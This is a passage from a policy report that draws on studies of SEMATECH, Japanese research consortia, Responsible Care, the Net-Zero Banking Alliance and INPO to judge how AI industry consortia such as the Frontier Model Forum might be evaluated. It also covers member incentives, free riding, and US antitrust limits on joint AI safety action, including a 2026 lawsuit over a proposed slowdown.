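The method also assumes that the League had no effect on non-members. Suppose the League published its test, and non-members used it to get rid of 6 unsafe answers. Without the League, non-members would have improved by 12, not 18, so the League's true effect on its members was 18. A consortium that shares its work with outsiders therefore looks less effective in this calculation than one that keeps it private.

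### SEMATECH: waste avoided or effort withdrawn?

Fourteen American chipmakers founded SEMATECH in 1987, when they were losing market share to Japanese rivals. The US government paid nearly half of SEMATECH's annual budget of about $200 million. Members paid 1 percent of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and lent the consortium more than half of its 400 technical staff.

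Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared research spending at members and non-members. They used accounts from 71 companies between 1970 and 1993, including six of SEMATECH's 14 founding members. The averages for research spending as a share of sales were:

| | Before 1988 | From 1988 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.5% | 11.4% | +0.9 points |
| Non-members | 7.4% | 11.3% | +3.9 points |

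The raw difference-in-differences is −3.0 percentage points. Part of this gap may exist because new companies spent more on research than the ones they replaced. After adjusting for each company's usual level of spending, its age, the year and its spending the year before, Irwin and Klenow estimated that SEMATECH reduced members' research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 points. They put the total reduction at about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending.

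Although SEMATECH was set up to strengthen research, a fall in its members' research spending could be a good sign. If 14 companies would each have paid for the same experiment and SEMATECH runs it once, they learn just as much while paying for one experiment instead of 14. Irwin and Klenow call this the "sharing" hypothesis. Under their alternative, "commitment", a consortium gets companies to spend more on research that they would otherwise neglect because rivals also benefit from it. The fall in spending fits the sharing hypothesis better.

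However, spending would also fall if members cut back on useful research and left it to SEMATECH. To tell whether they cut waste or useful work, we need to know what the research achieved. Members' profits rose relative to those of non-members, which is consistent with their having saved money, but the productivity estimates were too imprecise to be useful. Irwin and Klenow also polled all 14 current and past members, but only five replied. Three said that SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less by making research more efficient.

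The American chip industry recovered in these years, but Irwin and Klenow warn against giving SEMATECH the credit. The dollar fell, a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and the market shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors, all at around the same time.

Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, later rechecked the original data and found serious problems. The published results for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets were swapped. One estimate, printed as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been about 0.01. The comparison companies were also a poor match. Only 11 of the 71 companies in the sample, including all six members, made a broad range of chips, and 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors.

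Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, but their estimates still varied a lot with the choice of companies and methods. They thought SEMATECH had probably reduced members' research spending somewhat, but they did not think this settled the argument about why. Joint commitments can also reduce spending if rivals gain little from each other's research, and sharing can increase it. For example, two companies that split the cost of a project's early stages may then each be able to afford a final stage that neither would have started alone.

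Flamm and Wang see the clearest evidence of SEMATECH's value in the fact that members kept paying after the government subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before. This shows that members found SEMATECH worthwhile, but not that it was worthwhile for the public. Continued payment would be much weaker evidence of the Frontier Model Forum's value, because its fee is probably much lower and a company might pay it just to avoid the bad publicity of leaving.

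### Japanese consortia: which designs did better

SEMATECH was one consortium, so it can't show which kinds work best. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) studied about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. It counted companies' patents in the technologies each consortium targeted, before, during and after the project, and compared participants with similar companies that did not take part.

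Participants and non-participants both patented more after a consortium began, which suggests that the government chose fields that were already growing or that outsiders learned from the work. Participants' patents increased more. The gain was only about 5 percent in the version closest to difference-in-differences, which compared each participant with its own past as well as with non-participants. That figure counts patents in the United States, where Japanese companies tended to file only their more promising ideas.

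Judging a consortium early can be misleading. Participants' lead over other companies shrank between about the fifth and eighth years, then grew again. Patents that came directly from a consortium's research often belonged to the consortium, so Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies waited until it ended before filing their own. The Forum is only three years old, and its members may also have reasons to delay publishing what they learn.

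Consortia did better when their members worked on similar technologies. Branstetter and Sakakibara measured this similarity by the overlap between companies' patents, and the pattern held even when they compared the same company's results in different consortia. Basic research did better than applied research, according to ratings by the companies' own managers. Consortia whose members competed in many of the same product markets tended to do worse, though this result disappeared in the strictest tests. Neither running the research centrally nor having a bigger budget made a clear difference, and the budget result led Branstetter and Sakakibara to conclude that a consortium's design matters more than its budget.

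Some of the extra patents may have come from companies' own research, which they often ran alongside a promising consortium. The researchers couldn't see how much companies spent on that work. Patents would also be a poor measure of AI safety research, which companies often publish or keep secret instead of patenting. The Forum's members have similar technology, which is a good sign, but they compete directly for customers.

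An earlier study, *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998), found that frequent participation in consortia raised companies' research spending and what they got out of it. SEMATECH's members apparently spent less on research. A rise or fall in research spending is therefore not enough to judge a consortium.

### Responsible Care and pollution

Joint research can save a company money, but following a code of conduct usually costs it money. The best-studied example of such a code is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association set up in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent.

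The association required all its members to take part. The programme's six codes covered more than 100 practices but set no targets for results. For example, companies had to keep reducing waste, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. By the time of the first major study, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

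King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) covers 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each plant's emissions by how toxic the chemicals were, then compared the result with the emissions expected from a plant of that size in the same line of business.

Large and well-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, as were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. Simply comparing members with non-members would therefore make it look as if the programme caused pollution, so King and Lenox compared how quickly companies improved. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by less than 2, a difference-in-differences of about −9 points, which is the opposite of the effect the programme was meant to have.

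The evidence that membership slowed companies down is weaker than this suggests. The gap between members' and non-members' progress since 1990 was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. That test relies on the few companies that joined late or left early. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or already made the easy improvements. It is safer to conclude that members showed no sign of a benefit.

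A benefit to non-members is harder to rule out. Responsible Care told members to check the environmental practices of their suppliers and customers, and it may have drawn attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, the programme caused some of the non-members' progress, but the calculation counts that progress against it. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

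Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to account more directly for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join Responsible Care. That pressure should affect a Dow plant in Louisiana only through the programme, so if plants are cleaner when their company faces such pressure elsewhere, the programme is probably the reason. The argument fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and then uses it in Louisiana.

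This working paper covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. The 95 percent confidence interval for its main estimate runs from a 2 percent reduction in pollution to a 12 percent increase, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Even a 2 percent reduction would be small, since the average plant's pollution fell by 6 percent each year. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to other plants'. The researchers had no production figures, so they measured pollution per employee, which adds some uncertainty.

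In the published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger expanded the sample to 3,278 plants and reached the harsher conclusion that the programme made members' pollution worse.

Responsible Care seems to have done better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. An AI consortium could show the same pattern, with more progress against hackers and copycats than on risks that mainly affect the public. Evaluations should therefore measure several outcomes and report them separately.

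### What certification changed

Responsible Care later became stricter. The industry answered King and Lenox's findings by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every participant had to get independent certification.

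The pollution studies end in 1996 and 2001, before these changes. They are good evidence about self-regulation without outside checks, but not about how well Responsible Care works today. Certification is also limited because an auditor can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution without showing that the company pollutes less.

The 2005 certification rule lets researchers study outside checks separately from membership. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares accidents before and after the rule at 1,460 facilities, some in Responsible Care and some not, between 1995 and 2010. For companies that were members in both periods, the comparison isolates what certification added. An AI consortium that introduced audits several years after its launch would allow a similar test if someone had recorded members' practices before the audits began.

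King and Lenox's research may itself have helped to improve Responsible Care. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal government report that credits their work with a direct role in the improvement. He argues that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. They also tend to have impartial checks, often by third parties, and a forum for revising the rules.

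### Banks that promised net zero

A more recent example is the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which launched in 2021 and closed in 2025. Its members committed to cut the greenhouse gas emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) uses official records of bank lending in 19 European countries to examine what banks did after making climate commitments.

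The banks that made commitments tended to be the largest and those already lending the most to polluting industries, much like the companies that joined Responsible Care. After committing, they lent less to the sectors they had targeted, but banks without commitments changed their lending in much the same way. Looking only at the committed banks would therefore have made the commitments seem successful. The researchers could rule out an extra cut of more than 2.6 percent in committed banks' lending to companies in the targeted sectors.

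Borrowers were also no more likely to set their own climate targets after their bank made a commitment, which suggests that banks that kept lending to polluting companies did not persuade them to change. The banks did benefit, because their environmental and social ratings improved.

These commitments were only a few years old, and banks can't quickly withdraw from long loans, so a later study might find a larger effect. European regulators were also pressing all banks on climate risk, which could have narrowed the gap between the two groups. Still, the study shows why a consortium should not take credit for a change in its members without checking whether their competitors changed too.

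### The nuclear operators' institute

Advocates of self-regulation often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear operators founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because another accident at any plant could have threatened all of them. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other operators, then rates the plant. It shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives but does not publish them.

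INPO could draw on financial and regulatory pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection can cost an operator money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. King and Lenox quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO twice gave its assessments to the commission, which then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

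Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and American reactors became more reliable in the years after its founding. But every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. The regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from INPO, or whether INPO would have worked without the insurer and the regulator.

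AI companies have fewer of these supports. The Forum has not announced that members inspect each other, and no insurer is known to set AI companies' premiums by a Forum rating. Nuclear operators also had less reason to hide problems from one another, because regulation limited competition between them. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge members but don't belong to the association. INPO's record fits that idea, but it is only one case.

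### Designs that could work for AI

The Forum has the same problem as INPO, on a smaller scale. Its six members include nearly every leading American developer. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose the chemical industry partly because almost all firms in more concentrated industries tend to join a programme at the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify. The companies outside the Forum, such as xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, differ from its members in size, and some work under different laws.

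#### Scoring the past

The White House ranking, in which the Forum's members were well ahead, covers only one date, the end of 2024. Someone could use the same criteria to score what each company had published by June 2023, just before the Forum's launch, and subtract that from its 2024 score. This would remove any lead that members already had. But the Forum's founders signed the White House commitments only days before they announced the Forum, so this comparison would attribute the effects of both to the Forum.

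#### Late joiners

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, ten months after its launch. A researcher could measure how much their practices changed over the next year and subtract the change at the four founders. This would show whether joining brought the newcomers closer to the founders. The comparison assumes the founders had already gained most of what they would get from the Forum.

Even if Amazon and Meta improved the most of the six companies, that would be weak evidence that joining the Forum made a difference. There are only 15 ways to pick two companies out of six, so if membership had no effect and every pair was equally likely to improve the most, Amazon and Meta would still do so one time in 15, or about 7 percent of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 percent. Amazon and Meta also promised at the Seoul summit that month to publish safety frameworks,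 which could also explain an improvement.

#### Practices the Forum did not cover

The earlier comparison between practices that a document recommends and similar ones that it leaves out becomes stronger if it also covers non-members. Suppose a researcher lists ten practices of each kind for the Forum's briefs, then counts how many more of each the average company followed in 2026 than in 2023. These numbers are invented:

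| | Recommended practices | Other practices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members | +5 | +3 | +2 |
| Non-members | +3 | +2 | +1 |

Members adopted two more of the recommended practices than of the others. Non-members adopted one more, perhaps because those practices were becoming popular anyway. The Forum may account for the difference of one practice. Members' greater wealth mostly cancels out, because it should help them adopt both kinds of practice.

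The main weakness is that the Forum tends to write about practices its members already follow or plan to adopt, so members would adopt the recommended practices faster even if nobody read the briefs. The researcher can reduce this problem by excluding any practice that a member had announced before the Forum started work on it. She should also take the comparison practices from someone else's list, such as a government's, before she looks at who adopted them.

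#### Drawing lots

The Forum could produce much better evidence itself. It intends to try sharing information with developers outside its membership. If eight companies want to take part and the staff can only handle four at first, the Forum could draw lots for the first four places and compare the two groups after six months. There are 70 ways to choose four companies out of eight, so a clear result would be much harder to attribute to chance. The lottery would also prevent companies from going first because they are the keenest.

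Nobody should delay an urgent warning for an experiment, but a lottery would be reasonable for training sessions, test datasets or help with using the jailbreak ratings, since the Forum may have to introduce these gradually anyway.

#### Larger consortia

The AI Alliance is better suited to the methods that King and Lenox used. It has many members, which joined at different times, and many similar organisations are not members. A researcher could collect joining dates from archived membership pages, then check whether members documented the licences and origins of their datasets better after they joined. The researcher should compare universities with universities and start-ups with start-ups, since the Alliance includes both.

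The Partnership on AI has too few AI developers as partners to support firm conclusions about its effect on them, but it has many more partners among newsrooms and charities. A study of how newsrooms label AI-made images could compare those that signed up to its guidance with similar ones that did not.

#### Following one decision

Documents may be more useful than statistics for learning whether a consortium changed a single decision. If an auditor could compare drafts of Google DeepMind's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro from before and after the early results of the Forum's laboratory trial arrived, she could see whether those results changed a conclusion or only added a paragraph. Interviews can help too, but people often remember their own company as having had the idea first, and companies may not reply, as with nine of SEMATECH's 14 members. It is better to ask each company, before a joint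 project starts, to write down what it plans to do, and to compare that plan with what it does afterwards.

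## Why members join, pay and hold back

Members fund a consortium and provide much of its expertise, so what they hope to gain is a good guide to which promises it will keep.

### Five reasons to join

The simplest reason to join is to avoid paying for the same work several times. If each of the Dosage League's five members needs a $1 million trial of drug advice, a joint trial costs each of them $200,000. A consortium that exists for this reason should produce research that every member would otherwise have had to buy. Its members should also spend less on such research themselves, as SEMATECH's apparently did. The Forum's laboratory trial with novices is the kind of research such a consortium should produce.

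Companies also gain from a common standard if its value grows as more of them use it. A camera maker gets little from signing its pictures unless other companies' software can read the signature. This motive should lead to precise specifications for formats and definitions, where members care more about agreeing than about which version they choose, but it gives them no reason to agree on a safety threshold that would delay a product.

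Reputation matters most in industries that the public distrusts. In a chapter published by the US National Academies, Nash argues that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only where people think an industry lacks self-control, can't be trusted or is inherently unsafe. A code is risky for an association because members who dislike it can leave and still benefit from much of the association's lobbying. Companies that join for their reputation are likely to favour work that is visible and cheap, such as launches and statements of principle, and to do more of it after a scandal.

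Members may also hope to head off regulation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett start from the fact that campaigning for a law is expensive. Suppose a law on medical chatbots would be worth $10 million to patients, and their campaign for it would cost $4 million. They would gain $6 million, so they campaign. But if the League voluntarily gives them $7 million of the benefit, the law would add only $3 million, less than the cost of the campaign, so they drop the campaign. Patients end up with $7 million instead of $6 million and the companies avoid a stricter law, though the League has no reason to do much more than it takes to stop the campaign.

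Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found that American companies cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members, which the researchers treated as a sign that regulation was more likely. A consortium that wants to avoid regulation should therefore work harder when a law looks likely and ease off when it doesn't. The AI record is mixed. The Forum's founders announced it days after signing the White House commitments, which fits this pattern. But the companies planning the Standards Authority first wanted federal oversight, which is hard to explain if they only want to avoid regulation. They might want rules that are harder for smaller rivals to meet.

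Finally, a common opponent can bring rivals together quickly. Japanese competition united SEMATECH's founders, and Bloomberg Law described information sharing to counter Chinese model copying as a "rare collaboration". Members who join for this reason are likely to give each other practical help against outsiders but be much less candid about their own flaws.

### Why it pays to hold back

Whatever its reason for joining, a company may be able to enjoy the benefits while leaving the work to others. Economists call this free riding.

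Suppose the League has only two members, Aster and Birch, and each can do $3 million of work on a safety test. Every contribution improves the reputation of medical chatbots in general, which is worth $2 million to each company, whoever did the work. The table shows what each gains or loses in millions of dollars, with Aster's figure first.

| | Birch contributes | Birch holds back |
|---|---|---|
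| Aster contributes | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Aster holds back | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Birch contributes, Aster gains $2 million by holding back and $1 million by contributing. If Birch holds back, Aster gains nothing if it also holds back and loses $1 million if it contributes. Aster therefore does better by holding back in either case. Birch faces the same choice, so both hold back and gain nothing, although each would have gained $1 million if both had contributed.

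Penalties can change this. Here is what Aster gets under different rules:

| Rule | If Birch contributes | If Birch holds back | Aster's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 for contributing, 2 for holding back | −1 for contributing, 0 for holding back | Hold back |
| $2 million fine, audits always catch offenders | 1 or 0 | −1 or −2 | Contribute |
| $2 million fine, audits catch one offender in four | 1 or 1.5 | −1 or −0.5 | Hold back |
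| Expulsion, audits always catch offenders | 1 or 0 | −1 or 0 | Do whatever Birch does |

With weak audits, Aster's expected fine is $500,000, less than the $1 million it saves by holding back. The League would have to catch more than half of all offenders to make holding back unprofitable.

The last row assumes that an expelled company loses all the benefit of the other's work. If Birch holds back too, Aster has no benefit to lose, so the threat of expulsion gives it no reason to contribute. The threat can sustain a consortium only if some members are already contributing.

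If the League instead charges each company $3 million and does the work itself, both companies come out $1 million ahead. But Aster could do even better by leaving if the public still credited every chatbot maker for the League's work. The Forum can use fees to fund a laboratory trial, but not to make a company reveal a flaw in its own model.

Real companies deal with each other for years, which helps them cooperate. If Aster sends no warnings this year, Birch can stop sending its own next year. The Forum has only six members, so they can probably tell who contributes to the private channel even though outsiders can't. The Forum has not announced fines or audits for members that contribute little.

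### Who joins, and when

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two further problems. Members may relax their efforts once they have joined (moral hazard), and the companies with the worst records may have the most reason to join (adverse selection).

Lenox and Nash tested for adverse selection in 2003 by comparing four trade associations' environmental programmes. They found that programmes without explicit penalties tended to attract an industry's heavier polluters, while a credible threat of expulsion seemed to deter them. One of the four programmes, Responsible Care, had members that polluted more than similar companies.

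Companies that join late may also do less. In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010) studied Climate Challenge, a programme that the US Department of Energy and electric utilities set up in the 1990s to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Early joiners were more likely than late joiners to cooperate in substance rather than only symbolically. Delmas and Montes-Sancho attribute the difference to the pressures each group faced. For example, a regulator might be watching an early joiner, while a late joiner might mainly want to avoid being the last company outside the programme.

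The White House commitments show a similar pattern. In Wang and colleagues' scoring, the first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, the next eight averaged 45 percent, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13 percent. However, differences in company size and in how long each had before the cut-off could explain much of this. Amazon and Meta also both finished in the top six despite joining the Forum ten months late.

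The Forum also doesn't seem to shelter weak performers. None of the three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, is a member. They may lack the safety record the Forum requires for entry, or they may never have wanted to join. Adverse selection is a bigger risk for the AI Alliance, whose charity anyone can join for free.

### Which promises served the members

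If members' interests drive what the Forum delivers, we would expect it to have kept the promises that help them and neglected those that reduce their control or risk embarrassing them.

| Promise | Who gains most | Cost to members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share information among companies | Members | Legal work, some secrets | Kept late |
| Identify best practices | Members, regulators | Small, since many briefs describe existing practice | Briefs published |
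| Fund outside research | Members, the public | Money, shared with foundations and investors | About $9.2 million awarded |
| Publish a library of tests | Outsiders who want to compare models | Embarrassing scores | Not kept |
| Set up an advisory board | Academics, civil society | Some control over strategy | Dropped |
| Share information with governments | Public agencies | Attention from regulators | Not kept |
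| Support work on climate, cancer and cyber threats | The public | Staff time, money | Partly kept, for cyber threats only |

Delivery follows this line closely. Even the partly kept promise fits, because the one problem the Forum worked on, cyber defence, is also its members' own business. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given before Congress in June, lists three achievements that correspond to the first three rows: the information-sharing mechanism, the research money, and new risk management practices and standards.

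This is still weak evidence about motives. There are only seven rows, and it is easy to see a pattern once the results are known. A better test would have someone who hadn't seen the verdicts sort the promises. The neglected promises also tend to involve outsiders, and a very small staff may not have had time to make those arrangements.

Some cases don't fit the pattern. Companies publish their scores on the virology test even though high scores may alarm the public, and the Forum paid for the laboratory trial without knowing whether the results would embarrass its members.

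Consistent with the table, the Partnership on AI's review of developers found significant progress only on practices that companies had a business reason to adopt.

### Access Now's resignation

Nonprofits join for different reasons and have less power over the other members. Access Now, an international human rights organisation, joined the Partnership on AI in 2019, hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights (*We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*). It resigned on 13 October 2020.

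In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also found the Partnership's publications of little use, because the members disagreed so deeply. Access Now wanted to ban facial recognition and other biometric technology that makes mass surveillance possible, and concluded that the Partnership would never share its position.

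The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied that changing industry practice takes a long time and that it had been running programmes for only two years. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*, she said some companies had already made "incremental choices" because of their membership. She mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes, and pointed to work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies involved. On facial recognition, Lyons said the Partnership decides case by case where it can have the most impact and does not take a position on every question.

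Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, and the Partnership sought consensus, so it was never likely to recommend banning a product its members sold. Access Now could have foreseen that when it joined. Its complaint about consultation is more serious, because consulting civil society would not have required any company to give up a product. Over half of the Partnership's members were nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, but that majority evidently wasn't enough to ensure consultation.

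Leaving was also the strongest penalty Access Now could impose. Companies gain credibility from belonging to the same group as human rights organisations, and a public resignation takes some of it away. But the resignation letter is one member's judgement. The American Civil Liberties Union, which also campaigned against facial recognition, was still a partner in 2025.

### How antitrust law limits joint action

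*Self-regulating industry behavior* (1992) names free riding and antitrust law as obstacles to industry codes. The two are connected because the penalties that discourage free riding can make cooperation look like a cartel.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", so companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. A court could see a joint pause in AI development as a limit on output.

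The legal risk of a pause in AI development depends on how it is arranged. Felstead discusses a proposal by Alaga and Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses, carry more risk but are easier to defend than a binding agreement between the companies. Commitments, checks and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help prove that an agreement existed.

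Courts may not accept safety as an excuse either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association argued that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't the companies' customers.

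These worries already seem to affect the Forum. Schnabel and Crane quote Meserole's testimony that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify model copying, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Antitrust concerns may also have limited a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models, according to an analysis cited by ICLE, a law and economics research centre. Protecting trade secrets would be an equally good reason not to show a rival an unreleased model.

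Antitrust law can't explain everything the Forum failed to deliver. The Forum didn't name an advisory board or list public tests on a web page, though antitrust law didn't prevent it from doing either.

#### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot users sued the four companies in a federal court in California, as Fortune reported in *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The users argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent paid subscribers nationwide.

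The plaintiffs object to a private agreement, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that they trace the coordination to a July statement by senior employees of several labs. The employees described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

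The antitrust case will depend largely on whether a few public statements amount to an agreement. Praising a rival's essay is very different from promising to delay a model. But even a weak case can make companies more cautious, because antitrust defendants risk years of litigation and triple damages, as Felstead notes.

#### The argument over an exemption

Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin.

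Some members of Congress had been working for months on an AI antitrust exemption. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In the House, Latta proposed in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* that good-faith cooperation on certain AI security risks should not count as an antitrust violation.

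The later bill from Senators Schiff and Banks, which Latta co-sponsored, is more demanding. As Schnabel and Crane describe it, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before jointly delaying a model, and the department could still ask a court to stop them. A supporter from the advocacy group Encode AI argues in a release from Senator Schiff's office (2026) that companies would then "lose the excuse for staying silent".

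Opponents suspect the companies' motives. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time, Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration sees the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

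Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption too, but for more measured reasons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected experts' views on the question in November. The most common view was that existing law is adequate but official guidance would help. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if agencies could excuse a restraint on competition because it improved safety, they could later do the same for any fashionable social goal. At least one was open to a formal exemption.

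The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on an update. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

But guidance would not have blocked the September lawsuit. Schnabel and Crane had pointed out in August that statements by federal agencies don't protect companies from private plaintiffs or claims under state law. They have an interest in the bill, because their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised its sponsors, but the subscribers did file a private suit six weeks later.

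Whether companies need a law to protect them or only clear guidance probably depends on the type of cooperation. Clear guidance may be enough for most of what the three consortia have promised, because publishing tests, writing briefs and warning each other about attacks don't limit what anyone sells. Companies are unlikely to risk a binding joint delay, which would limit what they sell, without a law that protects them.

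### What consortia can do well

A consortium's work can be useful even when its members act out of self-interest. AI companies often see new attacks on their models before anyone else, and a government would struggle to write a good rating scale for jailbreaks without their help. In *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, Pitofsky, then chair of the FTC, argued that outdated readings of antitrust law should not block well-intended self-regulation. He also warned that companies can use self-regulation to damage rivals they can't beat in the market.

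Consortia can be fast when their members want them to be, as with the AI Safety Fund's first grants and the Forum's brief on model copying. Other work is slow, such as the Forum's information-sharing agreement, which took 20 months. The US government took as long to get from its first antitrust guidance on sharing cyber threats, in April 2014, to a law that protected such sharing.

Laws can also build on practices that companies have already tried. Developers can use the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code asks those with the most capable models to write and follow a safety framework. The companies that published the first frameworks deserve more credit for this than the Forum, whose brief came later.

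C2PA has a better claim. In October 2025 California passed AB 853, which from January 2027 requires large online platforms to detect records of where images and video come from and to tell users about them. The law covers records that follow widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA's specification is the obvious candidate, but the law doesn't name it, so it falls just short of the fifth step on the adoption scale. The Washington Post's upload test the same month suggests few platforms were telling users about such records voluntarily.

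## How industry consortia end, and the signs beforehand

Several of the promises on the list are due in 2027 or later, so it matters how long such consortia usually last. Older ones have closed for at least six reasons, and some left much more behind than others.

### Six endings

The Open Software Foundation ended in a merger. Seven computer makers, including IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Digital, founded it in May 1988 to develop a version of the Unix operating system that AT&T and Sun would not control. The rivalry with AT&T and Sun faded in the early 1990s. In February 1996 the foundation joined X/Open, an older standards body with many of the same members, to form The Open Group and combine their work on open systems. Much of the foundation's purpose survived, since The Open Group still certifies Unix systems.

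The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) ran out of companies willing to pay for it. American computer and chip firms founded it in 1982 to do long-range research, partly because they feared a large Japanese programme in advanced computing. Members came to prefer short projects with quick returns, and in June 2000 the board voted to dissolve MCC. Its best-known project, Cyc, an effort to write down common-sense knowledge for computers, continues at a company that split off from MCC in the 1990s.

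The Net-Zero Banking Alliance closed after its largest members left. Its commitments seem to have changed banks' lending very little. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to an AFP report on TerraDaily. Six major US banks quit after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, followed by Canadian and Japanese lenders. Some US lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust rules (Reuters, *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025).

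On 3 October 2025 the remaining members of the Net Zero Banking Alliance voted to end its operations immediately. The alliance's spokesperson described this to ESG Today as a move from a membership body to a "framework" (*Net Zero Banking Alliance Ceases Operations*). The guidance on setting climate targets is still public, but nobody has to commit to it. ESG Dive reported that banks would spend six to twelve months working out how to carry the work forward.

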